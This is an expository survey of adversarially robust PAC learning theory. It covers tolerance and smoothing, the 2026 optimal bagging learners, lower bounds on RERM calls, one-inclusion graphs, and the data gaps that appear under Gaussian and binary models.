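Tolerance is another way to avoid this failure. The learner only has to compete with the best robust error in H at the larger radius (1 + τ)r, so it can smooth a classifier by giving each query z the majority label that the classifier assigns to points within distance τr of z. Smoothing removes isolated mistakes such as those at 10.1 and 20.1.

Ashtiani and colleagues (2023) analyse a method of this kind called perturb-and-smooth. It moves each training input to a random point within distance (1 + τ)r, trains an ordinary classifier on the results and smooths it. If the smoothed classifier is wrong at some z within distance r of x, the ordinary classifier must be wrong on at least half of the ball of radius τr around z. In p-dimensional Euclidean space, that ball fills a fraction (τ/(1 + τ))^p of the larger ball from which the method draws perturbations of x. A classifier with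 a small enough error on random perturbations will rarely make so many mistakes around one input.

The guarantee applies when some classifier in H has zero robust error at the larger radius. It requires about (1 + 1/τ)^p times as many examples as ordinary learning. For τ = 0.1, that factor is 121 in two dimensions, but it has 817 digits for an image of 784 pixels. A more complicated learner in the same paper combines smoothing with boosting and needs about d·p·log(1 + 1/τ)/α examples, up to logarithmic factors.

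Without tolerance, perturb-and-smooth can fail even for threshold classifiers. Suppose the inputs −1 and 1 have the labels −1 and +1, and the adversary can move them by any distance less than 1. Only the threshold at 0 is robust, and the chance that a random perturbation lands there is zero.

Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, reach a similar sample size with a much simpler learner. It runs RERM once, at radius (1 + τ)r, and smooths the result. They call it "almost proper" because its output is a slightly altered member of H. Up to logarithmic factors, it needs

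[d(log d + p·log(1 + 1/τ)) + log(1/β)] / α

examples when some classifier in H has zero robust error at the larger radius. For 784 pixels and τ = 0.1, p·log(1 + 1/τ) is about 1,880. A variant that gives each query the label of the nearest point on a grid also covers the agnostic case.

A single run of RERM is enough because only fairly large regions of mistakes remain after smoothing. All such regions in a ball can be detected with k test points, so the proof can replace the infinite perturbation sets with finite ones, for which Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour had already bounded the VC dimension of robust errors by about d·log k. The learner never needs to find the test points.

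The smoothing step cannot be dropped in general. Ashtiani and colleagues adapt the 2019 construction so that tolerance does not help a proper learner. They give each classifier its own prime q, and where it had one exception near an input x, it now has infinitely many, at x + r/q, x + r/q², x + r/q³ and so on. Because the primes differ, no two classifiers share an exception, and the VC dimension is still 1. But the exceptions come arbitrarily close to x, so a classifier that fails at radius (1 + τ)r also fails at every smaller radius, including r.

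*Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) excludes such cases by requiring every input to lie in some ball on which the classifier's label is constant. Then a tolerant version of RERM succeeds without smoothing, so the learner is fully proper. The 2026 voting methods need neither this condition nor tolerance, and their sample bounds do not depend on p. However, they may have to run RERM many times.

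### Contrived and natural perturbations

The impossibility results are worst-case, so they do not show that adversarial training fails on natural data. RERM needs about as many examples as ordinary learning when the classifiers are halfspaces and each perturbation stays within a ball of fixed radius. Bhattacharjee and colleagues credit this result to Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018).

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found perturbation sets for which every proper learner fails on halfspaces whose boundaries pass within a fixed distance of the origin. They take a sphere around the origin with a radius slightly larger than that distance, so that every halfspace in the class labels some part of it +1. They then take 3n inputs, all labeled −1, and divide the sphere into patches, one for each group of n inputs. Each input's perturbation set consists of the patches whose groups contain it. A halfspace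 that labels any point of a patch +1 therefore has robust errors at all n inputs in that group, and the earlier counting argument applies. They consider such scattered perturbation sets unlikely in practice.

Montasser and colleagues left open whether any particular neural network architecture has a gap between proper and improper learning. Adversarially trained networks often make far more robust errors on new images than on their training images, but this does not establish that proper learning is the cause. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro wrote in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021) that they knew of no formal guarantee that adversarial training protects against attacks on new inputs, even attacks by the method used in training. Hanneke and Shaeiri propose testing whether a vote among adversarially trained models would reduce the gap between training and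 test performance.

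## How many examples does the best robust learner need?

In the worst case over data distributions, robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. This holds for every class H of finite VC dimension d and every choice of perturbation sets. In the realizable case, an improper learner can reach robust error α with probability at least 1 − β from a number of examples of order

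(d + log(1/β))/α.

In the agnostic case, a number of order

(d + log(1/β))/α²

is enough to come within α of the lowest robust error in H. No learner can improve on these rates for all perturbation sets at once, because ordinary learning, where U(x) contains only x, has matching lower bounds.

### Who proved what

Montasser proved the realizable bound in August 2026. Hanneke and Shaeiri independently proved both the realizable and agnostic bounds in September. Montasser's paper also includes an agnostic bound with an extra logarithmic factor and a lower bound on computation.

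| | Montasser | Hanneke and Shaeiri |
|---|---|---|
| Examples, realizable case | (d + log(1/β))/α | (d + log(1/β))/α |
| Examples, agnostic case | (d·log²(d/α) + log(1/β))/α² | (d + log(1/β))/α² |
| Resampling | draws examples with replacement | keeps each example with probability 1/2 |
| Lower bound on RERM calls | about d* | none |

Both papers disclose substantial help from AI models. Montasser used ChatGPT Pro and Codex to develop several ideas and proofs. Hanneke and Shaeiri write that their main technical ideas came out of a long exchange with ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro and Fable 5.

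The improvement over the 2019 bound can be exponential in d. For d = 10, the factor d·d*, which could reach 20,470, shrinks to 10. The new bounds also remove a factor of log k from an earlier bound by Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour for perturbation sets of at most k points.

All these bounds are for the worst-case distribution. On an easier distribution, far fewer than d/α examples may be enough for an ordinary learner but not for a robust one, so the gap between them can still be large.

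### Two ways of bagging

Leo Breiman introduced bagging in 1996 as a practical way to stabilise predictions. In 2016, Hanneke gave the first ordinary learner to achieve the optimal realizable bound, using a majority vote over carefully structured subsamples of the data. Larsen (2022) then proved in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* that plain bagging achieves the same bound with only logarithmically many resamples. The 2026 robust learners also take a majority vote, but they train each classifier with RERM.

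Montasser's learner for the realizable case works as follows:

1. It sets the number of resamples, N, to be of order d* + log(1/β).
2. For each resample, it picks a random whole number t between n/4 and n − 1.
3. It draws t examples with replacement from the first t training examples and runs RERM on them.
4. It outputs the majority vote of the N classifiers.

To analyse the vote, Montasser leaves one example (x, y) out of a fixed set of n examples and bags the rest, training a classifier on every possible resample of n − 1 draws. If the vote is wrong at some z in U(x), at least half of these classifiers are wrong at z. A resample of n − 1 draws from the full set misses (x, y) with probability (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which is at least 1/e, or about 37%. So at least 1/(2e), or about 18%, of all classifiers trained on resamples of the full set are wrong at z.

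Such agreement on a mistake is rare. Once we fix one perturbation for each input in advance, ordinary learning theory applies to RERM. A recent theorem then shows that if we square the share of classifiers that are wrong at each example's chosen point and average over the examples, the result is at most of order d/n. The share can therefore reach 18% on at most a fraction of order d/n of the examples, and the vote can fail on no more than that when we leave each example out in turn.

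Hanneke and Shaeiri call their method binomial bagging. In its exact form, it has two steps:

1. For every subset A of the n training examples, including the empty one, it runs RERM on A and obtains a classifier h_A.
2. It labels each query by the majority vote of all 2^n classifiers, with ties going to +1.

Choosing a random subset is the same as flipping a fair coin for each example to decide whether to keep it. The subset's size therefore has a binomial distribution, which is where the name comes from.

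We can see how the vote helps using the six inputs from 10 to 60, all labelled +1, and the 15 classifiers, each with exceptions near a different pair of inputs. Suppose the data are 10, 20, 50 and 60, and that when several classifiers fit equally well, RERM returns the one with exceptions near the two largest inputs missing from its data.

If we leave out 60 and run RERM once on 10, 20 and 50, it returns the classifier with exceptions near 40 and 60, which has a robust error at 60. Binomial bagging instead runs RERM on all eight subsets of 10, 20 and 50. The four that contain 50 give the same classifier as before, and the four without it give the classifier with exceptions near 50 and 60. The two classifiers have their exceptions near 60 at different points, so every point near 60 gets at least four of the eight votes for +1, and the vote is correct there. The same happens when we leave out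 50, and leaving out 10 or 20 causes no error for either method. A single run of RERM therefore fails on two of the four examples, and the vote fails on none.

### Why the vote fails on at most 60d examples

Hanneke and Shaeiri consider any n examples that some classifier in H labels without robust errors. They leave out each example in turn, apply binomial bagging to the other n − 1, and check whether the vote has a robust error on the missing example. They prove that it does for at most 60d of the examples, however large n is. The proof only requires counting subsets.

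Let q be the number of failures. For each failure, on an example (x_i, y_i), choose a witness z_i, a point in U(x_i) that the vote mislabels. Of the 2^n subsets of the data, 2^(n−1) omit example i, and their classifiers vote when we leave i out. Since the vote is wrong at z_i, at least half of these classifiers are wrong there, which is at least a quarter of the classifiers from all 2^n subsets. Averaged over all 2^n subsets, a classifier is therefore wrong on at least q/4 witnesses.

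An average this high means that many subsets produce many errors. Let g be the share of subsets whose classifiers are wrong at q/5 or more witnesses. No classifier is wrong at more than q witnesses, and the remaining classifiers are wrong at fewer than q/5. The average is then at most

g·q + (1 − g)·q/5.

For this to reach q/4, g must be at least 1/16.

Next, write down for each subset's classifier which witnesses it mislabels. This error pattern depends only on the labels that the classifier gives to the q witnesses, because the correct labels are fixed. Sauer's lemma, a standard result on the VC dimension, says that classifiers from H can label q points in at most (eq/d)^d ways if q ≥ d ≥ 1. At least 2^n/16 subsets have patterns with q/5 or more errors, so at least one such pattern must occur for

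2^n / (16(eq/d)^d)

subsets or more.

However, a pattern with many errors cannot occur often. If a subset contains example i, RERM fits that example robustly, so its classifier is correct everywhere in U(x_i), including at z_i. A subset whose classifier is wrong at z_i must therefore omit example i. Every subset with the pattern in question omits the same q/5 or more examples, and at most 2^(n−q/5) subsets do so. Comparing the two counts gives

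2^(q/5) ≤ 16(eq/d)^d.

At q = 60d, the left side is 4,096^d and the right side is about 16 × 163^d. Since 4,096/163 is about 25, which is more than 16, the inequality is false for every d ≥ 1. It stays false for larger q because the left side grows exponentially with q and the right side only polynomially, so q is less than 60d. If d = 0, the class contains a single classifier and there are no failures.

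The result implies a bound on expected error because the examples are independent draws from the same distribution. Given n + 1 random examples, each is equally likely to be the one we hold back for testing, so the expected robust error after training on n examples is at most 60d/(n + 1). With d = 10 and n = 60,000, the bound is 600/60,001, or about 1%.

The constant 60 has to work for every d. For d = 10, the inequality already fails at q = 350, which lowers the guarantee to about 0.6%.

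### From the average to a high probability

A learner with an expected error of 1% can still occasionally have a much larger error. The expected error alone only implies that the error exceeds 20% with probability at most 5%. Both papers obtain a stronger guarantee by adapting a method that Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy developed for ordinary learning in 2023.

In Hanneke and Shaeiri's version, the learner applies binomial bagging to the first t examples for every t from about n/4 to n − 1, then takes a majority vote of the classifiers. If the vote is wrong at some perturbation of an example, at least half of the classifiers are wrong at that same perturbation. The vote's robust error is therefore at most twice the classifiers' average robust error.

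The proof bounds that average by testing each classifier, trained on the first t examples, on example t + 1. The first t + 1 examples are in random order, so each is equally likely to come last, and the test fails with probability at most 60d/(t + 1). There are about 3n/4 such tests. Although they are not independent, standard concentration inequalities show that the number of failures is unlikely to be much larger than expected. The robust error is therefore of order (d + log(1/β))/n with probability at least 1 − β. Montasser achieves the same effect by picking t at random for each resample.

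### When no classifier in the class is perfect

In the agnostic case, RERM may have robust errors even on the examples it was given, so the counting argument no longer applies. A fixed majority rule is also too crude, because it discards how close each vote was. Hanneke and Shaeiri keep the vote shares and learn where to draw the line between the two labels:

1. The learner sets k to n/3, rounded down. For every t from k to 2k − 1, it applies binomial bagging to the first t examples and records, for each possible query, the share of classifiers that vote +1.
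2. It averages these k shares to get a score between 0 and 1 for each query.
3. On k further examples that it has not used so far, it finds the threshold with the fewest robust errors.
4. It labels a query +1 if its score reaches the threshold and −1 otherwise.

The analysis again compares the examples inside a random subset with those outside. Inside the subset, RERM makes no more robust errors than the classifier that is best for the whole sample. RERM's errors there average at most half of that classifier's total, because each example is in the subset with probability 1/2. Outside the subset, errors at fixed witnesses exceed those inside by at most order √(dn) on average, by a standard bound for classes of VC dimension d.

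A more careful count, which ignores small losses on each example, gives a bound that improves when some classifier in H is nearly perfect. If R* is the lowest robust error in H, the learner's robust error exceeds R* by at most a constant times

√(R*·(d + log(1/β))/n) + (d + log(1/β))/n.

When R* = 0, only the second term remains, which gives the realizable bound. Lowering R* from 0.5 to 0.01 makes the first term about seven times smaller. The learner does not need to know R* or d.

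Montasser's agnostic learner uses a general reduction from the 2019 paper. It runs RERM on the whole sample to find the largest part that some classifier in H fits robustly, then boosts the bagging learner on that part. It outputs a majority vote of majority votes. The reduction works with any realizable learner, but introduces the factor of log²(d/α).

### The price in computation

Exact binomial bagging is impractical, since even 100 examples have 2^100 subsets. A random sample of the classifiers is enough if its vote shares are close to those of the full vote at every possible query simultaneously. For a fixed accuracy and confidence, a sample of order d* classifiers achieves this, where d* is the dual VC dimension.

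This is why Montasser's learner makes on the order of d* + log(1/β) RERM calls. A sampled version of binomial bagging needs on the order of d* + log(n/β) calls for each value of t. In both cases the calls are independent, so they can run in parallel, unlike the boosting rounds of the 2019 learner.

Ordinary learning needs far fewer calls. Recent work has shown that a majority vote of three classifiers, each from a separate run of empirical risk minimisation, is an optimal learner. Montasser proves that so few calls are not enough for robust learning in general. A learner that has access to the class only through RERM can fail if it makes fewer than d* calls, even if it is improper and may combine the returned classifiers in any way. For every such learner, every d and every sample size, there is a class with VC dimension d and d* = 2^(d+1) − 1, and a robustly realizable distribution, for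 which the learner's robust error exceeds 1/5 with probability at least 1/3. For d = 10, 2,046 calls can therefore be too few, no matter how many training examples are available.

The case d = 1, where d* = 3, shows why two calls can fail. The class contains a huge number of classifiers, including a target with no robust errors. The training data leave so many candidates that RERM is very unlikely to return the target. Suppose the two calls return classifiers 1 and 2. Montasser's construction then contains two inputs, u and v, with the following labels.

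| Classifier | Label of u | Label of v |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Classifier 2 | +1 | +1 |
| All others, including the target | +1 | −1 |

On most test examples, the adversary can present u if the correct label is +1 and v if it is −1, so a robust predictor must label u +1 and v −1. However, the construction randomly shuffles the inputs, and neither returned classifier distinguishes u from v. The learner therefore has almost no information about which of them should be labeled +1 and which −1, and whatever labels it assigns, it is wrong about half the time.

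More training data would not help, because the construction repeats this arrangement in a very large number of separate blocks, each with its own shuffling, and almost every test example comes from a block absent from the training data. For general d, a pair like u and v exists whenever we can divide the returned classifiers into two groups of at most 2^d − 1 each. Such a division is possible for up to 2^(d+1) − 2 classifiers, one fewer than d*.

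In the worst case, robust learning can therefore require a lot of computation even though it needs few examples. Many natural classes avoid this problem. For halfspaces, d* is at most of order d, and for feed-forward networks with threshold activations it is at most polynomial in d. If RERM is also efficient for such a class, Montasser's method gives an efficient robust learner in the realizable case. In the agnostic case, the learner must also be able to check efficiently whether a classifier has a robust error on a given example. The lower bound does not apply to a learner that can inspect the class directly.

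### What is known for a fixed perturbation set

The bounds in terms of d hold for every choice of perturbation sets, but particular choices can make learning much easier. Suppose H contains every classifier on an infinite set of inputs, so that d is infinite, and the adversary can turn any input into any other. A predictor can then be robust at an input only if it gives every input the same label. If a perfectly robust classifier exists, it is constant, and a single example shows which label it gives.

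A less extreme example uses halfspaces without an offset on inputs with infinitely many features. If the adversary can change all but k of the features arbitrarily, only those k are useful, so a learner can ignore the rest and learn from a number of examples proportional to k, even though d is again infinite.

To find the right number for each pair of H and U, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022) extended a tool from ordinary learning in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, the one-inclusion graph of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth (1994). The original graph starts from n fixed inputs. Its vertices are all the ways classifiers in H can label those inputs, and an edge joins two labellings that differ at one input, where the other n − 1 labels don't determine the last one. The direction given to an edge determines which label the learner predicts. The edges can always be directed so that at most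 d of them leave any vertex, which limits the average leave-one-out error to d/n.

Under attack, the learner sees only a perturbation z and not the original input, so different perturbations of the same input could lead to different graphs and contradictory predictions. The global one-inclusion graph avoids this by including all possible datasets from the start:

- Each vertex is a dataset of n labelled examples on which some classifier in H has no robust errors.
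- An edge joins two datasets that share n − 1 examples if their remaining examples have opposite labels and overlapping perturbation sets. Each point z in the overlap gives a separate edge.

For example, suppose the classifiers are thresholds on a line and r = 2. One dataset labels the inputs 1 and 4 as −1, and another labels 1 as −1 and 7 as +1. Thresholds above 6 are robust on the first dataset, and thresholds above 3 and up to 5 are robust on the second. The perturbation sets of 4 and 7 overlap between 5 and 6, so a learner trained only on the example at 1 cannot determine whether the query 5.5 came from 4 or from 7. The direction of the edge for z = 5.5 decides whether the learner predicts −1 or +1.

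An example in a dataset causes a robust error if at least one of its edges points away from that dataset, because the adversary can then choose the corresponding z. The number of such examples is the dataset's adversarial out-degree, and dividing it by n gives the leave-one-out robust error. Montasser and colleagues direct the edges to minimize the largest adversarial out-degree. The resulting learner is nearly optimal for every pair of H and U. With 2n − 1 examples, its worst-case expected robust error is at most four times the lowest that any learner can achieve with n.

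The graph also yields a dimension D that plays the role of the VC dimension for a given pair. It is the largest n for which some finite part of the graph has an adversarial out-degree of at least n/3 at some vertex, however we direct the edges. H is robustly learnable with respect to U exactly when D is finite. In the realizable case, the number of examples needed is at least of order D/α and at most of order

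(D·log²(D/α) + log(1/β))/α.

In 2022 the three authors conjectured that D is never more than a constant times d. Montasser's 2026 result proves this.

D is hard to work with because its definition involves every way of directing the edges. The 2022 paper proposes a simpler candidate, the full-degree dimension. This is the largest n for which some finite part of the graph gives every vertex at least one edge for each of its n examples. It equals the VC dimension when U(x) contains only x. According to Hanneke and Shaeiri, it is still open whether the full-degree dimension determines the sample complexity for every pair of H and U, up to factors that depend only on α and β.

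Finding the optimum for a fixed pair also requires a different kind of algorithm. Montasser and colleagues call a learner local if it is given H but is given perturbation sets only for its training examples. Adversarial training and the 2026 bagging methods are local, but randomised smoothing is not, because it uses the perturbation set when answering a query.

The following construction shows how much a local learner can lose. For every whole number k, there is an input a_k labelled +1, an input b_k labelled −1 and a third input z_k. A coin flip for each k decides which one of a_k and b_k the adversary can turn into z_k. For every possible combination of labels on the inputs z_k, H contains a classifier that gives them those labels and labels every a_k and b_k correctly.

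A learner given U needs no training data, because it can give each z_k the label of the input it could have come from. A local learner can only guess when k is absent from its sample. If the distribution is uniform over the inputs a_k and b_k for 3n values of k, a sample of size n leaves most of these values unseen, and the learner's expected robust error is at least 1/6. The 2026 bounds do not cover this class, because its VC dimension is infinite.

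## When does robustness need more data than accuracy alone?

In the worst case, robust and ordinary learning need the same number of examples up to a constant factor, but on a particular data distribution robust learning can need far more. Schmidt and colleagues proved in 2018 that this gap exists for a very simple distribution made of two Gaussian clouds, one for each label.

### Two Gaussian clouds

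In the Gaussian model, a fair coin decides the label y, and the input is

x = yμ + σg,

where μ is a fixed vector that the learner doesn't know and g is a vector of p independent standard normal numbers. Inputs labelled +1 lie around μ, and inputs labelled −1 lie around −μ. The length of μ is √p, so a typical coordinate of μ has a size of about 1. The adversary may change every coordinate of an input by up to r.

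Suppose p = 1,000,000, σ = 20 and r = 0.25, and every coordinate of μ is 1 or −1. The noise in each coordinate is twenty times as large as the signal, but the million coordinates together reveal the label clearly. The halfspace with weight vector μ has a score y(μ·x) with a mean of 1,000,000 and a standard deviation of 20,000. The adversary can lower the score by r times the sum of the absolute weights, or 250,000, which still leaves the mean 37.5 standard deviations above zero. A nearly perfect robust classifier therefore exists, and the remaining problem is to learn one.

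For ordinary accuracy, one example is enough. The learner multiplies the example's input by its label to get the weight vector w = μ + 20g. On a new input, the mean of the score y(w·x) is still about 1,000,000, but its standard deviation rises to about 400,000 because the noise in the weights now multiplies the noise in the input. An input is misclassified when its score falls below zero, which is 2.5 standard deviations below the mean. This happens for about 0.6% of inputs.

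The same classifier fails completely under attack. Its average absolute weight is about 16, so the adversary can lower the score by 0.25 × 16 × 1,000,000 = 4,000,000, four times its mean.

More examples help because averaging reduces the noise in the weights. If w is the average of yx over n examples, the noise in each coordinate of w has standard deviation σ/√n. As long as this noise dominates, the average absolute weight is about 0.8σ/√n. The mean score stays at p, while the adversary's gain shrinks to about 0.8rpσ/√n. The mean score is the larger of the two when

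n > (0.8rσ)²,

which is 16 in this example. With thirty examples, the robust error is below 0.1%.

How the rate depends on p is determined by how large σ can be. After one example, the standard deviation of the score is about σ²√p, which is well below the mean score, p, only if σ is at most a constant times p^(1/4). When σ is at that limit, r²σ² is of order r²√p. Here r²√p = 62.5, which agrees with the earlier calculation up to a constant factor. If p were a hundred times as large and σ grew in proportion to p^(1/4), one example would still give an accurate classifier, but a robust one would need about ten times as many examples as before.

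The formal theorem of Schmidt and colleagues guarantees a robust error of at most 1% from 64r²√p examples when σ is at most p^(1/4)/32 and r is at most 1/4. A single example is enough for robustness too when the radius r is at most p^(−1/4)/4, which is about 0.008 with a million coordinates.

### A limit for every algorithm

No method could do much better than averaging. To prove this, Schmidt and colleagues suppose that μ is random, with standard normal coordinates. Given n examples, μ then has a Gaussian distribution centred on m, the average of the data moved towards zero. To the learner, new positive inputs therefore follow a distribution centred on m, and new negative inputs follow one of the same shape centred on −m.

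If no coordinate of m is larger than r, the adversary can subtract m from every positive input and add it to every negative one. Both classes are then centred at zero and look identical to the learner, so every classifier is wrong half the time on average. A typical coordinate of m is about √n/σ in size, and the largest of p such coordinates is about √(2 ln p) times as large. The attack therefore works when n is below roughly r²σ²/(2 ln p), which explains the logarithmic factor between the upper and lower bounds. The published lower bound has 8 in place of 2.

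This attack uses only one perturbation per label. The same m fools every learner trained on the same data, similar to how altered images that fool one neural network often fool another.

The lower bound is more informative about how the required number of examples grows with p than about any problem of moderate size. With a million coordinates, σ = 20 and r = 0.25, it implies that any algorithm trained on one example has an expected robust error of at least about 29%. It gives no useful limit for two examples, although averaging needs more than sixteen.

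The same gap appears in transformers, the type of network behind large language models. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) studies a simplified transformer adversarially trained on many two-cloud tasks. The transformer then receives labelled, unaltered examples of a new task in its prompt and classifies a query without changing its parameters. It needs one example to come within a fixed distance of the lowest possible error if the query is unaltered, and on the order of √p examples to come within the same distance if an adversary has altered the query.

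### Binary features

The gap disappears under a different distribution. In the binary model of Schmidt and colleagues, every coordinate of x is 1 or −1. Each label has a pattern of signs that is the exact opposite of the other label's. Each coordinate of an input agrees with its label's pattern with probability 1/2 + τ. If p = 1,000,000 and τ = 0.04, a coordinate agrees 54% of the time, and one example again gives a classifier with less than 1% standard error.

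Linear classifiers have the same difficulty here as in the Gaussian model. If r is above 3τ (0.12 in this example), every linear classifier has a robust error of at least 1/6, regardless of how much data it is trained on. Below that radius, learning a robust linear classifier requires on the order of r²p examples, up to a logarithmic factor. When τ is of order p^(−1/4), this can be as many as √p examples.

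A slightly non-linear classifier avoids the problem by first replacing each coordinate with its sign. Every original coordinate is 1 or −1, so a change smaller than 1 cannot alter its sign, and this thresholding step recovers the original input exactly. One example is then enough for robustness at any r below 1. No such step can remove the need for more data in the Gaussian model, because the lower bound there also covers non-linear methods.

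The two distributions are about equally easy for ordinary learning, but one has a gap of order √p and the other has none. So the number of examples needed for ordinary accuracy does not predict the number needed for robustness.

### Early evidence from images

Schmidt and colleagues also measured how robustness grows with training set size on MNIST, CIFAR10 and SVHN, a collection of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers. They drew random subsets of increasing size from each dataset, each containing the previous one, and trained convolutional networks on them with several attack radii. They then attacked the networks with 20 steps of projected gradient descent and recorded the best accuracy any training setting achieved.

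On all three datasets, reaching a given accuracy on attacked images took considerably more training images than reaching it on unmodified ones. This was clearest on SVHN, which had enough images for standard accuracy to level off while robust accuracy was still rising. On CIFAR10, an adversarially trained network fitted its training images almost perfectly even under attack, but its robust accuracy on test images was only 47%. Its standard accuracy on test images was about 87%, so the failure to generalise was mainly in robustness.

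The prediction about thresholding also held. MNIST images are almost entirely black and white, and replacing the network's first layer with a fixed thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of images it needed. Even with ordinary training, the modified network was nearly as robust at r = 0.1 as the best networks of the time. The same change made no significant difference on CIFAR10, whose pixels take many intermediate values.

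These experiments show how much data adversarial training needed for particular networks, but the best possible learner may need less. The Gaussian lower bound does not establish how much that learner would need for photographs either. Schmidt and colleagues point out that real images may have much less noise than their model, and that a learner with prior information about μ could need fewer examples.

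### Why the worst-case bounds still hold

The Gaussian gap is consistent with the 2026 worst-case theorems, as the numbers for halfspaces show. The two may seem to conflict, and Hanneke and Shaeiri call their result particularly striking in light of the gap.

The best classifier in the Gaussian model is a halfspace, and halfspaces in p dimensions have VC dimension d = p + 1. With a million coordinates and α = 0.01, the worst-case bound of order (d + log(1/β))/α is about 100 million examples, ignoring its constant factor. A robust learner in the Gaussian model needs only about thirty. That is still more than ordinary learning needs, because ordinary learning is unusually easy on this distribution and takes only one example. On the hardest distributions for halfspaces, ordinary learning already needs on the order of p/α examples, and robust learning needs at most a constant factor more.

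The worst-case theorems compare the number of examples that ordinary learning needs on its hardest distribution with the number that robust learning needs on its hardest distribution, and these may be different distributions. Schmidt and colleagues instead compare the two tasks on the same distribution, which is closer to the situation of someone who has one dataset and wants to know how many more examples robustness will require.

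They ended their 2018 paper by asking whether the order of p examples that suffices for learning halfspaces would also suffice against an adversary at test time. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal showed the same year that it does for perturbations within a ball of fixed radius, because the robust errors of halfspaces then also have VC dimension p + 1.

### Classes with space between them

Gaussian clouds overlap, so even the best classifier has some error, which attacks increase. For general pairs of Gaussian clouds, Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020) derived bounds in which the gap in data requirements depends on the ratio between the lowest robust error and the lowest standard error. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021) proved in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* that, for halfspaces, a gap can also arise when both of these errors are zero.

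When the classes are widely separated, ordinary learning does not need more data as the number of coordinates grows. The maximum-margin method picks the halfspace whose boundary is as far as possible from both classes. The margin is the distance from that boundary to the nearest input, and ρ is the diameter of the data divided by the margin. With n training examples, the expected standard error is at most of order ρ²/n. If ρ is constant, this bound is of order 1/n for any number of coordinates.

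Robust learning depends on how much of the margin remains after the attack. This excess margin is the distance between the best boundary and the nearest perturbation set around any input. The table shows the order of the number of examples needed for an expected error of α, with ρ held constant in the last two rows.

| Data for learning a halfspace | Ordinary learning | Robust learning |
|---|---|---|
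| Worst case | p/α | p/α |
| Wide margin, no excess margin | 1/α | p/α |
| Wide margin, wide excess margin | 1/α | 1/α |

Without excess margin, the perturbation sets of the two classes touch the same boundary from opposite sides. Only one halfspace may be perfectly robust, even though many others separate the unaltered inputs. To find the robust one, the learner must see inputs close to the edges of both classes, and the number it needs grows with the input dimension p. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that for every learner and every number n of training examples, some distribution of this kind gives an expected robust error of at least a constant times p/n.

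With excess margin, a small change to the perceptron is enough. Whenever the standard perceptron's weight vector w misclassifies a training input x with label y, the algorithm adds yx to w. The adversarial perceptron first moves x to the worst point z in its perturbation set, and adds yz to w if w misclassifies z. Its expected robust error is at most of order ρ_r²/n, where ρ_r is the ratio of the diameter of the data, including all perturbation sets, to the excess margin.

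For example, suppose the data have a diameter of 20 and the adversary can move inputs by a Euclidean distance of up to 1. If the margin is 1.5, ρ² = (20/1.5)² ≈ 178, while ρ_r² = (22/0.5)² = 1,936, about 11 times as large. If the margin shrinks to 1.1, ρ² rises to about 331, but ρ_r² rises to 48,400. As the margin approaches 1, ρ_r grows without limit, so the guarantee becomes useless.

Excess margin, like the gap between the two radii in (r, r′)-robust learning, helps because the learner does not have to place its boundary exactly.

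### When perturbations change the true label

The gap is much larger, exponential in p, under the error-region definition, which compares the predictor's output with the true label of the altered input. Diochnos and colleagues prove this for halfspaces on Gaussian inputs by combining the fact that most inputs lie near even a small region of errors with a limit on what can be learned from a finite sample.

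For standard Gaussian inputs, if the predictor is wrong on a region of probability q, then at least a fraction

Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + r)

of all inputs lie within a Euclidean distance r of that region, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. With p = 10,000, a typical input has length 100. Suppose the adversary can move it by r = 5, or 5% of its length. To keep the robust error at 1%, the learner needs Φ⁻¹(q) to be at most −7.33, so q can be no larger than about 10⁻¹³.

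No learner can reliably achieve such a small error from a moderate sample. If two halfspaces disagree on a fraction 2q of inputs, a sample much smaller than 1/q probably contains none of those inputs, so the learner cannot tell which halfspace is the true one. Whatever it outputs is wrong on at least a fraction q of inputs for one of the two. In this example the learner needs trillions of examples, while ordinary learning of the same halfspaces to 1% error needs on the order of a million. If r is a fixed percentage of the typical length √p, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with p.

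The answer is different for the robust error R(h) because R(h) uses the label of the original input. If the true halfspace passes through the centre of the Gaussian cloud, nearly every input is within a distance of 5 from its boundary. The true halfspace then has a robust error of almost 100%, while a classifier that always predicts the same label has a robust error of only 50%. An agnostic learner only has to come close to the best classifier in the class, which it can do with on the order of p/α² examples. This task is easier, but the resulting predictor is of little use.

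Under the error-region definition, the true halfspace always has zero error, so the learner has to get its own error close to zero. The exponential bound therefore does not apply to problems where the allowed changes preserve the true label, as tiny changes to photographs usually do.

### Filling the gap with unlabelled data

Collecting inputs is often cheap, while labelling them takes human work. Much of what a robust learner needs to know doesn't depend on labels, because a predictor can be wrong under attack only if its output changes within U(x) or was already wrong at x. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, use the resulting inequality,

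R(h) ≤ P[some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ h(x)] + P[h(x) ≠ y].

The learner can estimate the first term from unlabelled inputs and needs labels only for the second. It has to keep both terms small, because a constant predictor makes the first term zero without learning anything.

In the Gaussian model, Zhai and colleagues' method needs only one labelled example. It finds the direction along which the unlabelled inputs vary most. The two clouds lie on opposite sides of the origin along μ, so with enough data this direction is close to that of μ or −μ, and the method uses the labelled example to choose between them. For r up to 1/2, on the order of p unlabelled inputs are enough for a robust error of at most 1%.

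Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, reduce the number of unlabelled inputs with self-training. They set the noise so that n₀ labelled examples give a standard error of at most 1/3. Their learner works in two steps:

1. It averages yx over the n₀ labelled examples and uses the resulting classifier to guess labels for the unlabelled inputs.
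2. It averages the unlabelled inputs, each multiplied by its guessed label, and uses the result as the final weight vector.

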